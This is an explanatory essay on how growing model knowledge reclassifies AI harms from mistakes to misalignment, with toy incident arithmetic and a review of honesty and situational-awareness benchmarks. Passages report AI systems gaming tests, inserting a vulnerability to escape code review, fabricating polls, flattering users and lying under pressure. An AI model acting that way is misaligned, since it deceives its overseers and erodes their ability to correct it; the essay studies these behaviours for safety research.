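# How growing model awareness turns AI mistakes into AI misalignment, and what that does to incident statistics

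## How knowledge separates AI mistakes from AI misalignment

Some AI safety researchers classify harms by whether the AI system knew it was causing them. In terminology published in April 2025, Google DeepMind calls a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and says it has made a mistake if it causes harm without knowing it. The distinction matters to engineers because misalignment and mistakes call for different remedies. It also matters to anyone who counts AI incidents, because the same power cut or bad advice can be either one depending on what the system knew, and newer models generally know more than older ones.

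*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper divides the pathways to harm into four areas. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately uses the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help attacking infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny but that it knows are wrong. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, where the system did not know that the outputs would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. Structural risks arise from interactions among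 many people, organisations and AI systems, where fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

A harm counts as an AI mistake only if it results from a short sequence of outputs, so that the surrounding society stays roughly constant while the system acts. Slower harms are structural risks. If the user asked for the harm or intended it, the case is misuse. Only the system's knowledge separates a mistake from misalignment, a rule called the knowledge-based line.

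### Why DeepMind drew the line there

Shah and colleagues grouped pathways to harm into the four areas according to which measures would block them. They therefore sorted by abstract features, such as which actor has bad intent, and not by subject matter, such as cyber attacks. They name a main driver for each area: an adversarial user for misuse, an adversarial AI for misalignment, the complexity of the real world for mistakes, and factors such as incentives and culture for structural risks.

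AI mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering should work about as well on them as it does on human mistakes. Shah and colleagues add four measures: making the systems more capable, keeping them out of settings with extreme stakes, checking each action with a "shield" before it takes effect, and deploying in stages. An AI that knows what its overseers would object to is a different engineering problem, because it may behave well during tests and badly afterwards. To address this, DeepMind's plan combines training meant to produce an aligned model with monitoring and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider.

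After distinguishing mistakes from misalignment, the paper sets mistakes aside because Shah and colleagues think they are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, which the paper defines as harm consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They allow for exceptions in military uses and in research that yields a dangerous technology nobody foresaw. A self-driving car crash is not severe by this definition, and neither are most events in an incident database. Anyone who sorts everyday incidents by the knowledge-based distinction is therefore using it for a purpose its designers did not have in mind.

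They also warn that the areas are "not a categorization", because they can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the developer's servers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. In the AXRP podcast episode *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), the interviewer Daniel Filan told Albanie, one of the co-authors, that a model which knowingly does a bad thing at a user's request seems to fit both definitions. Albanie agreed, and said that the areas are mainly useful for organising mitigations. He added that the list leaves out the possible suffering of AI systems.

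In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger thezvi points out other gaps. A person can defer to an AI a little more each month and end up with less control over their own life, though nothing along the way counts as misuse, misalignment or an AI mistake. A user can also ask for the wrong thing and get exactly that. Such overlaps and gaps matter little for planning defences. They matter more for counting incidents, because some incidents will fit two categories and others none, and whoever keeps the count has to decide how to record them.

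### What it means for a system to know

The distinction between mistakes and misalignment depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use in an unusually wide sense. They define behaviour as misaligned if it does harm and the harm has "intrinsic reasons" that the system's designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and which must therefore be present somewhere in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. If researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations, to predict the factor, then the factor counts as intrinsic and the system "knows" it in this sense.

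Extrinsic reasons lie in the environment, in facts that the system did not have. Harm that depends on such a fact is a mistake.

Intrinsic reasons have two sources, which Shah and colleagues admit are hard to distinguish. The inputs to training may be wrong, for instance a reward function that reinforces the wrong behaviour, or the model's cognition may be flawed for some other reason, leaving it with false beliefs or unwanted goals. In both cases the fault is in the model, and an examiner can in principle find it by studying the model on the inputs in question. The examiner has to look at the deployment as well to recognise a mistake.

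The expansive reading of "know" covers "instinctive" biases, sincere but wrong beliefs instilled by training, and harms that the system makes no attempt to hide. Shah and colleagues compare it to counting a person's unconscious biases among the things that person knows, and say they chose the definition's short wording for simplicity. On the narrow reading, a system knows only what it can state or demonstrably uses when it acts. This is closer to ordinary speech and to how people talk about the paper. When Filan summed up misalignment as a model doing a bad thing "knowing that it's bad", without anyone else getting it to do so, Albanie called this a good high-level summary.

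DeepMind's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), defines misalignment as the pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions, regardless of what the AI knows. It uses "accidents" for what the paper calls mistakes. In its example, an AI asked to buy cinema tickets hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. If the AI has no idea that anyone would object, it is misaligned by the announcement's definition but has made a mistake on the narrow reading of the paper's. On the expansive reading, the two documents mostly agree, because a bad goal left behind by training is an intrinsic reason whether or not the system recognises it as bad. A figure for "misalignment" therefore means little unless its publisher says which of these definitions it uses.

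### The examples

The paper's standard example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line is due for maintenance. The line burns out and causes an outage. In a smaller case, an AI tells a user a joke about death that would be funny on most days, but nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral. In both cases the missing fact lies outside the system, so the harm counts as a mistake on both the narrow and the expansive reading. The same is true when a medical AI sees only digital records and the doctors passed on the important information by word of mouth.

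Designing a novel compound with destructive properties that nobody expected is also a mistake, for a different reason. The system has its full instructions and knows why it is designing the compound, but it doesn't know a relevant fact of chemistry. Shah and colleagues point out that even an overseer who knew everything the system knew would have approved the design, so better oversight of the system's reasoning would not have helped.

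johnswentworth, in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, imagines a near neighbour of this case. Someone asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. The design works and the plans spread. It is also easy to turn into a bomb, which the model would have said if anyone had asked, and nobody did. From the outside this looks like the compound over again, but here the dangerous fact was in the system from the start. The expansive reading counts it as known. The narrow reading arguably does too, since the model could have stated it, although nothing in the story suggests that the fact played any part while the model worked on the design. Whether the model also knew that its developer would object to its silence is a further matter, and the scenario leaves it open.

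The paper's present-day example, glue on pizza, is less clear than it looks. In May 2024 AI Overviews, the feature that puts AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results, suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Digital Trends reported that the advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was plainly a joke. In *AI Overviews*, a post about the episode, Google also blamed sarcastic and "troll-y" forum content. Shah and colleagues classify the case as a mistake because AI systems can fail to recognise sarcasm.

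This case differs from the funeral because the joke was in the source material, where a human reader could recognize it. If a probe on the model's activations had detected "this is a joke", the relevant factor would have been inside the system, and on the expansive reading the answer would look like misalignment. Calling the answer a mistake therefore assumes that nothing inside the model registered the joke, and readers can't check that assumption from the text of the answer.

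The readings disagree completely about the biased loan system. Decision-support software has often rejected loan applications from minority groups at disproportionate rates. Shah and colleagues classify this as misalignment, and the possible intrinsic reason they give is a part of the model that changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. Such a model uses the applicant's status, but it need not contain any information about unfairness or about what the bank or the developer would think of the result. On the narrow reading, it does not know that it is doing harm, so the rejections are mistakes.

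The stock-trading example from Shah and colleagues could count as either a mistake or misalignment. Training rewards the AI for making money and penalises it when someone catches it insider trading. This may select for a model that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps one that forgets the fraud altogether. On the expansive reading, this is misalignment, because the reward is the reason for the fraud. On the narrow reading, it is a mistake, unless some part of the model tracks whether a trade will be caught and uses that to choose its trades. Shah and colleagues mention such a mechanism as a possibility. If it exists, the model is using knowledge that its stated beliefs leave out.

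### Four kinds of knowledge

Knowing that an act is harmful and unwanted means knowing several things. Shah and colleagues do not list them, but their examples differ in which one the AI does not know.

1. Facts about the world, which hold wherever the system runs: worn power lines fail under heavy load, glue is not food, forum users joke.
2. Facts about the present situation: this line is due for maintenance, this user is at a funeral.
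3. The consequences of the action: more current through this line will cause an outage.
4. What the developer wants: the developer would not accept the outage.

On the narrow reading, a system causes harm knowingly only if it has all four. The grid agent may well know that worn lines fail and that its developer wants the power to stay on, but it lacks one fact about one line and so cannot work out the consequence. The outage is therefore a mistake. The chemist AI is missing a fact about the world, and the sincere trader is wrong about what its developer wants. These gaps also need different fixes. Shah and colleagues trace mistakes to a lack of capabilities or of information. A maintenance log would have been enough for the grid agent, but the chemist AI could not have learned what its compound could do from any document about its deployment.

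Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how it is trained and deployed, and what circumstances it is in. Most of this is knowledge of the present situation, but a model that knows what its training rewarded and penalised also has good evidence of what its developer wants. Situational awareness is largely separate from technical knowledge, such as chemistry or electrical engineering, and a model could be strong in one and weak in the other.

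Under the short definition, a system is misaligned only if it knows it is acting against the developer's intent. Under the precise definition, which gives the expansive reading, misalignment depends on whether the designers would endorse the reason behind the output. An outside judge can decide that even if the model contains no trace of the designers' wishes, so the loan system is misaligned despite having no concept of a developer. A model that learns more about its developer's wishes can therefore move from mistakes to misalignment on the narrow reading, but on the expansive reading many of the same harms were misalignment already.

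Neither reading requires malice. Summaries of the four areas tend to replace "knowingly" with "on purpose". thezvi does this, as does co-author Anca Dragan in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, which describes an accident as a bad outcome that the AI causes "not on purpose". Purpose is a stricter test, because a system can knowingly cause a harm it doesn't intend in pursuit of another goal. *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, discusses Anthropic's chatbot and argues that an AI can know a behaviour causes harm without that knowledge affecting what it does. The city-planning AI in Shah and colleagues' own example is misaligned on either reading, even though it means well. It knows that most people would dislike its plan and fabricates polls in the plan's favour, believing that the residents would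 agree with it if they knew better.

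## Why growing knowledge moves harms across the line

An AI system's harmful act can be a mistake, in the DeepMind paper's sense, only if the system lacks some relevant fact. Once the system learns that fact, it either foresees the harm and does something else, or causes the harm anyway, which counts as misalignment. Making a model better informed may therefore raise its misalignment figures, even if the developer changes nothing else.

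Shah and colleagues do not draw this conclusion when they set out the four areas. It is an inference from their definitions, combined with some assumptions about how models develop:

1. A harm is a mistake only if the system did not know that its output would lead to harm the developer did not intend.
2. As models improve, they recognise harmful and unwanted actions in a larger share of the situations where such actions are open to them.
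3. A model that recognises such an action either refrains or goes ahead. If it refrains, there is no harm. If it goes ahead, it causes the harm knowingly, which is misalignment.
4. Models sometimes go ahead.
5. The number of these situations, and the rate at which models go ahead when they know, stay about the same from one generation to the next.

If all of this holds, newer models cause more misalignment and fewer mistakes without being any more willing to do harm.

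The definition of a mistake comes from Shah and colleagues, and the choice between refraining and going ahead follows from it. The other claims are about actual models and could be false. The argument depends heavily on the claim that models sometimes go ahead. A model that never did harm knowingly would stop causing each harm once it understood it, and nothing would cross the line. So a rising misalignment count shows that a model is sometimes willing to do harm, but not that it has become more willing.

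A known harm can also happen without being misalignment. If the user asked for it, it is misuse. The developer may also accept the harm. For example, a grid agent might overload an ageing line because the alternative is to cut off a hospital, and its operators might have done the same. Other cases are hard to classify because the agent is unsure. An agent with an out-of-date log might estimate a 30% chance that the line will fail and take the risk. Lawyers would call a person who did that reckless, but the DeepMind definitions have no such middle category and don't specify how sure a system must be before it "knows". Many harms would probably go through this unclear stage as they move from mistake to misalignment.

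### The joke and the power line, with more information

In the funeral example, nobody had told the assistant where the user was. Suppose the assistant now remembers past conversations. On Monday the user asks for help with a eulogy for her father and mentions that the funeral is on Thursday at 2:00. At 2:15 on Thursday she sends an idle message, and the assistant replies with the joke about death.

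The missing fact is now inside the system, in a memory file. But the software may not have fetched Monday's note, in which case the network that wrote the joke never received it. Whether the "AI system" knew then depends on whether the system is the network alone or the network plus its memory, and anyone who records incidents has to settle that in advance. If the software did fetch the note, the model still has to connect the date with the time, predict that the joke will hurt, and understand that its developer wouldn't want that. If it misses any of these steps, the joke is still a mistake on the narrow reading. A well-behaved model that completes them all drops the joke, but a model that training has pushed towards constant jokiness might tell it anyway, which would be a very minor case of misalignment.

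The power line goes through similar stages. The operators connect the grid agent to the maintenance log so it can look up which lines need work, but it may not check, or the log may be three weeks out of date. Temperature sensors on the line are better, because the agent receives their readings without requesting them. Now the agent has evidence that the line is overheating, predicts an outage and knows that its operators want to avoid one. If it shifts the load elsewhere, it prevents the outage. If it overloads the line anyway, perhaps because training rewarded it for meeting demand and never penalised it for ruining equipment, the outage is misalignment, although customers lose power just as they did when it was a mistake.

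In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the warning of a danger comes from a 2024 scientific publication. The danger is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. An AI doing research might have developed it without understanding the risks, they write, "were it not for the advance warning we already have". The example comes close to describing a harm that changes from a mistake to misalignment. An AI that created mirror life before the warning would have made a mistake, but one that had learned of the warning and went ahead against its developer's wishes would be misaligned.

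### The arithmetic

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let N be the number of opportunities for harm, meaning situations in which a harmful action is open to the AI. The awareness share, k, is the share of those opportunities in which the AI knows that the action would be harmful and unwanted. When it knows, it takes the action at a rate a, the knowing-harm rate, which measures its disposition. When it doesn't know, it takes the action at a rate u, the unknowing-harm rate. Then:

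Knowing harms (misalignment) = N·k·a

Unknowing harms (mistakes) = N·(1 − k)·u

Misaligned share of all harms = k·a / (k·a + (1 − k)·u)

The table assumes 10,000 opportunities, a knowing-harm rate of 2% and an unknowing-harm rate of 10%. These figures are invented, and only k changes from row to row.

| Awareness share (k) | Knowing harms | Unknowing harms | Total harms | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
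| 0.2 | 40 | 800 | 840 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 500 | 600 | 16.7% |
| 0.9 | 180 | 100 | 280 | 64.3% |
| 1.0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100% |

As k goes from 0.2 to 0.9, misalignment rises to 4.5 times its earlier level and total harm falls by two thirds, though the AI's disposition doesn't change. The AI now understands 7,000 more opportunities. Without that understanding it would have done harm in 700 of them, and with it, it does harm in 140. Five mistakes therefore disappear for each misalignment that appears.

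The misalignment count rises whenever N·k·a rises. If N stays fixed and k goes from 0.2 to 0.9, the count falls only if the knowing-harm rate, a, drops from 2% to below about 0.44%. A developer who made the model four times less willing to do known harm would still see the count rise from 40 to 45. However much the model learns, the count can't exceed N·a, which is 200 when a is 2%.

The ratio of knowing to unknowing harms is k/(1 − k) times a/u, so the misaligned share rises with k whatever the rates a and u are, as long as neither is zero. This makes the share a very poor measure of disposition, because a model that knew everything relevant would have a misaligned share of 100% even if it did harm only once in a million opportunities.

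Total harm equals N·(u − k·(u − a)). It falls as knowledge grows if the model does harm less often when it knows than when it doesn't. If the two rates are equal, total harm stays the same, and if the knowing-harm rate is higher, total harm rises. This last case is plausible because a system has reason to take some harmful actions only if it understands them. A coding agent that cheats by editing its own tests has to know where the tests are and what counts as passing. With a knowing-harm rate of 15% and the other figures as before, total harm would rise from 1,100 to 1,450 as k rose from 0.2 to 0.9.

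Growth in use increases both kinds of harm in proportion, so the share of each stays the same. If the better-informed model in the table had three times as many opportunities, it would cause 540 knowing harms and 300 unknowing ones. The total would return to its original 840, but most of those harms would now be misalignment.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The table treats the 7,000 newly understood opportunities as a random sample, which they almost certainly wouldn't be. Models learn early the facts that people often write down, such as that glue isn't food, and learn unrecorded facts late or never. The opportunities a model still doesn't understand may be the ones in which ignorance does the most damage. Suppose the ignorant model does harm in 30% of the 1,000 opportunities that the improved model still doesn't understand, which accounts for 300 of the original 800 mistakes. Those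 300 remain after the improvement, so the total is 480 instead of 280, and the misaligned share is 37.5% instead of 64%. The misalignment count still rises to 180, but total harms fall by much less than in the table.

The knowing-harm rate can also differ between old and new cases. Training a model on examples of unwanted behaviour teaches it that the developer objects and also makes it less likely to behave that way. For knowledge gained this way, 2% may be much too high. Facts from a sensor or a web search come without such training. If the rate in the newly understood cases is 0.5%, misalignment rises only from 40 to 75. If it is 5%, misalignment rises to 390. The average knowing-harm rate also changes, to 0.8% or 4.3% respectively, although the model treats each kind of case exactly as it would have before if it had known. So even a change in the measured rate of knowing harm doesn't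 prove that the model's disposition has changed.

### Harder work

Another problem is that k depends on both the model and its work, and people give better models harder jobs. An agent that has learned to look after one power line may move on to the regional grid, where there is far more it doesn't know. If opportunities doubled to 20,000 and k settled at 0.5, the model would cause 200 knowing harms and 1,000 unknowing ones. Both misalignment and mistakes would be higher than in the first row of the table.

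Shah and colleagues expect the potential harm from mistakes to grow significantly as AI systems become more agentic, because their outputs increasingly affect the real world. They also say that when an AI breaks a complicated problem into nested subproblems, the part that solves a subproblem may lack the goals and constraints that explain why it matters. The part that combines the solutions may lack information about how the other parts produced them. They compare this to the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, where upper management didn't take low-level concerns seriously enough. In such a system, one part can act without a relevant fact that another part contains.

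There is some experimental evidence that models fail differently on hard tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts. Bias is a consistent lean towards a particular wrong result, and variance is inconsistency between attempts:

Error = bias² + variance

The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, where a model's errors are entirely consistent, to 1, where they are entirely inconsistent. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. In three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. The researchers studied the effect of size using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.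 Larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, larger models made less coherent errors, though that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But a model can fail inconsistently without being ignorant, so this doesn't show that mistakes will persist. An agent that deletes a database in one attempt out of thirty may have had a clear instruction in its context every time to leave the database alone. A model with a firm false belief will give the same wrong answer on every attempt, and on the narrow reading each of those answers is a mistake. The experiments therefore don't measure k. They are better evidence against assuming that the harms a model causes knowingly are parts of a plan.

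The tasks also had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives were not meaningfully wrong for them. They worry that where an objective is badly specified, the error it causes would come to dominate, because the other kinds of error shrink as models become more capable. This is much like the migration argument, since in both, greater capability removes other errors and leaves those that training built in.

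### Knowledge that the model doesn't use

A model can also fail to use a fact it has. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports an early example in Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it could, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little but didn't solve the problem.

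The paper calls a model "intent misaligned" if it produces one output where the user would prefer another, despite having two capabilities. It must be able to produce the preferred output, and to distinguish situations where the user wants one from those where the user wants the other. The paper describes alignment as lacking a satisfactory formal definition, so it presents these only as sufficient conditions. Capability here includes latent abilities, even those that researchers can bring out only by fine-tuning the model on a small amount of data. A model too weak to write the correct code can't meet the conditions, but it can if it later becomes strong enough and still writes bad code. Greater capability can therefore turn a failure into misalignment under this definition, as it can under DeepMind's four years later. The paper's definition, however, depends on what the model could do,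 not on what it knew about harm.

The share of harms that count as misalignment depends heavily on whether unused knowledge counts as knowing. Suppose the model with k = 0.9 makes no use of the relevant fact in 3,000 of the 9,000 opportunities it understands. In those cases it does harm 10% of the time, as it would if it were ignorant, which makes 300 harms. It does another 120 harms where it uses what it knows and 100 where it knows nothing. If "knowing" includes whatever the model could state if asked, 420 of the 520 harms (81%) are misalignment. If the fact must have played a part in the action, 120 (23%) are. Both versions fit the narrow reading, so "knew" in an incident report may have either meaning.

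### What changes on the expansive reading

The figures so far are based on the narrow reading. Under the expansive reading, many training flaws in weak systems already count as misalignment, so fewer cases are left to change from mistakes to misalignment as models' knowledge grows.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, resembles the biased loan system in this respect. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which users told a model whether they liked an argument and asked it to comment. The model's evaluation agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. They classify this behaviour as misalignment. On the narrow reading, any resulting harm is a mistake until some later model recognises what it is doing.

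The choice between the two readings of "know" can reverse the trend in misalignment. Suppose that half of the unknowing harms in the table, both before and after the improvement, come from training flaws that the designers wouldn't endorse. The expansive reading counts those as misalignment too. As k rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the number of misalignment cases rises from 40 to 180 on the narrow reading but falls from 440 to 230 on the expansive one. The misaligned share rises on both readings, from 52% to 82% on the expansive one.

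Cases like the power line can still move from mistake to misalignment on the expansive reading, and may do so earlier, because that reading counts more factors as intrinsic as models get better at predicting. An agent that receives only load and voltage data might learn to detect a worn line from small fluctuations. If a probe on its activations can identify the worn lines, the line's condition is an intrinsic factor on the expansive reading, though the outage may still be a mistake on the narrow reading.

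The expansive count therefore also depends on who examines the model. With a better probe, examiners can find a factor that an older probe missed, so they could reclassify a mistake as misalignment a year later, even though the model and logs haven't changed. "In principle" includes probes that nobody has built yet, so the count can never be final.

### Artefact or real change?

When growing knowledge causes a rise in misalignment, the rise can be seen as an artefact of the definition. On this view, the model does less harm than before and is no more willing to do it, so only the labels have changed. The opposing view is that the rise marks a real change in the kind of harm that remains. Shah and colleagues take neither side, so the case for each has to draw on work about related questions.

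One way to test the artefact view is to change the definition and see whether misalignment still rises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a system as misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. This definition doesn't depend on what the system knows. If all the harms in the table conflict with someone's intentions, misalignment by this definition falls by two thirds.

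*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, uses "misalignment" for visible breakdowns that a developer has to correct. One of its two types is failing to infer what the developer meant beyond the literal instruction. On the narrow reading, an agent that does harm because it misunderstood the developer has made a mistake, so the same event can count as misalignment under one definition and not the other. Misalignment of this type should fall as agents get better at working out what developers mean. But the same improvement gives agents the knowledge of developers' wishes that they would need to do harm knowingly. Many researchers call a system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and by that standard a change in knowledge alone would make no difference. The rise in misalignment appears only when knowledge is part of the definition,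 which is a strong point for the view that the rise is an artefact.

A philosophical argument seems to support this too. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that harmful outcomes can't by themselves establish that a system was misaligned. If people work out what was "intended" after the event, almost any failure can count as misalignment. He imagines an AI that invents the transformer, the network architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, judging by outcomes would make that AI misaligned in retrospect, even though the invention may have been in line with what people wanted and knew at the time. In another example, an AI helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, and a new pathogen later turns out to depend on a very similar one. Judging by outcomes would again change the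 status of the AI's act because of a fact that nobody had at the time.

This supports the artefact view less than it first appears to. Großmann objects to judging alignment in hindsight. He wants it judged against targets fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. The knowledge-based line already avoids hindsight, because it depends on what the system knew when it acted. On the narrow reading, the AI in 2000 would not be misaligned. A standard based on what was knowable would also become stricter as models improved, since a grid agent with sensors and a maintenance log can know much more than one without them.

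The case for calling the change real is that the two kinds of harm need different remedies. Better capabilities and information cure mistakes, but they don't stop a model that already knows what it is doing. In the table, perfect knowledge would prevent 640 of the first model's 840 harms, but only 80 of the harms caused by the model with k = 0.9. Halving the knowing-harm rate would prevent 20 harms in the first model and 90 in the second, about a third of the second model's total. A developer who kept buying sensors for the second model would be spending money on the wrong remedy. The categories exist to match harms to remedies, so they should reflect this change.

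Codex provides a partial precedent. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, reports that larger Codex models wrote more correct code overall, even from buggy prompts, but the performance gap between buggy and clean prompts widened. As in the table, absolute performance improved while the part of the problem that capability didn't fix became more prominent. The gap was measured in the code itself, so a change of labels could not have produced it. The likely cause is imitation, since buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code. That is a flaw of training, and there is no sign that Codex knew it was doing harm, so only the shape of the trend is comparable.

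The change also has a benefit. Shah and colleagues point out that an overseer can ask an AI about the side effects of its plan. If the AI knows of a harmful one, it can either admit it or hide it, and a decision to hide it would appear in its cognition, where researchers could in principle look for it. Giving the AI better information won't prevent a harm that has crossed the line, but questioning the AI or studying its internals might reveal it. Neither method would reveal a harm the AI doesn't know about.

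A higher count alone is not evidence of a worse disposition, as the artefact view holds, but the count still matters because the harms that remain need different treatment. The artefact view is also based on the assumption that more knowledge does not change the knowing-harm rate, which may not be true. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the evidence as mixed on whether two of the main causes of misalignment become easier or harder to address as systems become more capable. These are goal misspecification, where training rewards the wrong thing, and goal misgeneralisation, where the model draws the wrong lesson from its training. The 2026 edition cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback processes used to train them. This is a somewhat different point, but it is a reason not to treat the rate as fixed.

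Shah and colleagues describe how a model could cause harm more often as it gains more ways to pursue the same goal. In one scenario, developers reward a coding system for the number of its changes they deploy, and it learns to aim for deployment instead of good code. At first it writes efficient code with mediocre tests and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it enough to give it more permissions and less oversight, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. Shah and colleagues add that a model which knows its goal isn't the one its designers intended has an incentive to deceive them. If knowledge works like this, it increases both the number of harms a model understands and the rate at which it commits them, so relabeling mistakes as misalignment would explain only part of the rise.

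## Experiments on whether models know when they do harm

The argument that harms move from mistakes to misalignment depends on two testable claims. The first is that newer models recognise harmful and unwanted actions in a larger share of cases, so the awareness share, k, rises. The second is that models sometimes take such actions after recognising them, so the knowing-harm rate, a, is above zero. The evidence about a is stronger. Experiments relevant to k mostly measure one component of awareness at a time, such as general knowledge or a model's understanding of its own abilities, and some of these components have grown much faster than others.

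### What newer models know

Newer models know far more recorded facts, meaning facts that anyone can look up. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked language models neutral questions about such facts, including the US poverty rate in 2020. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, held the correct belief in 40.6% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B, a model of the same size from late 2024, reached 75.6%. Across 27 models from five families, the rank correlation between training compute and accuracy was 0.87, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. So if a harm depends on a recorded fact, such as whether glue is food, a newer model is less likely to have caused it out of ignorance. These scores don't show whether models know unrecorded facts, such as the state of a particular power line.

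Situational awareness needs separate tests. The *Situational Awareness Dataset* (Laine et al., 2024) has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some test whether a model knows facts about itself, and others whether it can predict its own behaviour or tell if a text comes from training, testing or real use. All 16 models tested beat chance. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, scored highest but fell far short of the human baseline on some tasks. Models fine-tuned as chat assistants did better on the dataset than their base models, but not on tests of general knowledge. Fine-tuning a model as an assistant can therefore raise this part of k without improving its general knowledge.

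A year later, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested models with tasks instead of questions. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* includes eleven challenges that require an agent to work out facts about itself or its surroundings and then use them, and five that test whether it can get around oversight. The researchers found no concerning level of either ability in the frontier models of the time. These tests are demanding, though, and a model could fail all sixteen and still know that its developer objects to cheating.

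Models have made much less progress in knowing their own limits. An agent can do harm simply by failing, for example by starting a database repair it can't complete, and it can foresee that harm only if it knows it will probably fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident. Most gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they could solve than to the ones they couldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was the exception, as successive models appeared to become less overconfident and better at telling the two groups of tasks apart.

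The same researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for a solved task and charging $1 for a failed one. They picked the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half of the offers. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. All the models made approximately rational choices given their own estimates of their chance of success, but those estimates were too high, which made their decisions worse.

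That pattern fits a low k. On the narrow reading of "know", an agent that takes on a risky job because it expects to succeed is making a mistake, and it may keep making such mistakes long after it has learned every relevant fact about databases. But the contracts put only the model's own earnings at stake, so the experiment can't show how an agent would choose if it expected someone else to bear the loss.

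Working on a task doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models 500 software repairs and asked for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and models with explicit reasoning were no better at predicting their success than models without it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports overconfidence even after agents had finished. The largest gap was Gemini's, which estimated its success rate at 77% when it was really 22%. Calibration tended to be best when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs in the work. Whether a model "could state if asked" that its work was faulty may therefore depend on how someone asks.

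*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) separates what models know about AI in general from what they know about themselves. It compares six small and mid-sized models with three frontier models, each with and without reasoning. The frontier models were not detectably more accurate in describing their own tendencies. When the models saw the test items and predicted their own responses, the frontier group scored 0.36 and the smaller group 0.32. The frontier models' predictions also matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. They seem to have learned how AI assistants usually behave, but not which of those habits they share.

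*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which larger models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when the answer options were in the right format. But *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), which covers five models from a small Ministral to GPT-4.1, finds no systematic link between a model's size and how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, although the smaller models answered fewer questions correctly.

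The share of harms that models cause knowingly is therefore probably rising unevenly. Harms that a model can recognize from common knowledge, or from knowing what developers generally object to, should change from mistakes to misalignment early. Harms that result from an agent overestimating its abilities should change late, and giving agents harder work may keep producing them.

### Lies that contradict a model's own beliefs

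Most tests of truthfulness can't separate lying from ignorance, since a model that gives a false answer may believe it. Ren and colleagues separate them by asking about the same fact under different conditions. Their benchmark, MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), contains 1,500 examples. Each pairs a checkable proposition, such as a figure for the US poverty rate (11.4% in 2020), with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false. A typical prompt might ask for a press statement in which the truth would be inconvenient.

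To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask it about the proposition three times with no pressure. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, or the model lacks the knowledge to answer, they record "no belief". A second language model reads every response and notes which answer it commits to, and a program compares the results. With S for the statement under pressure, B for the belief and T for the truth:

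Lie: S ≠ B

Inaccurate belief: B ≠ T

A model that believes the poverty rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. Any resulting harm would count as a mistake on the narrow reading. One part of the benchmark omits the belief questions because the prompt supplies the facts that the model then has a reason to misreport.

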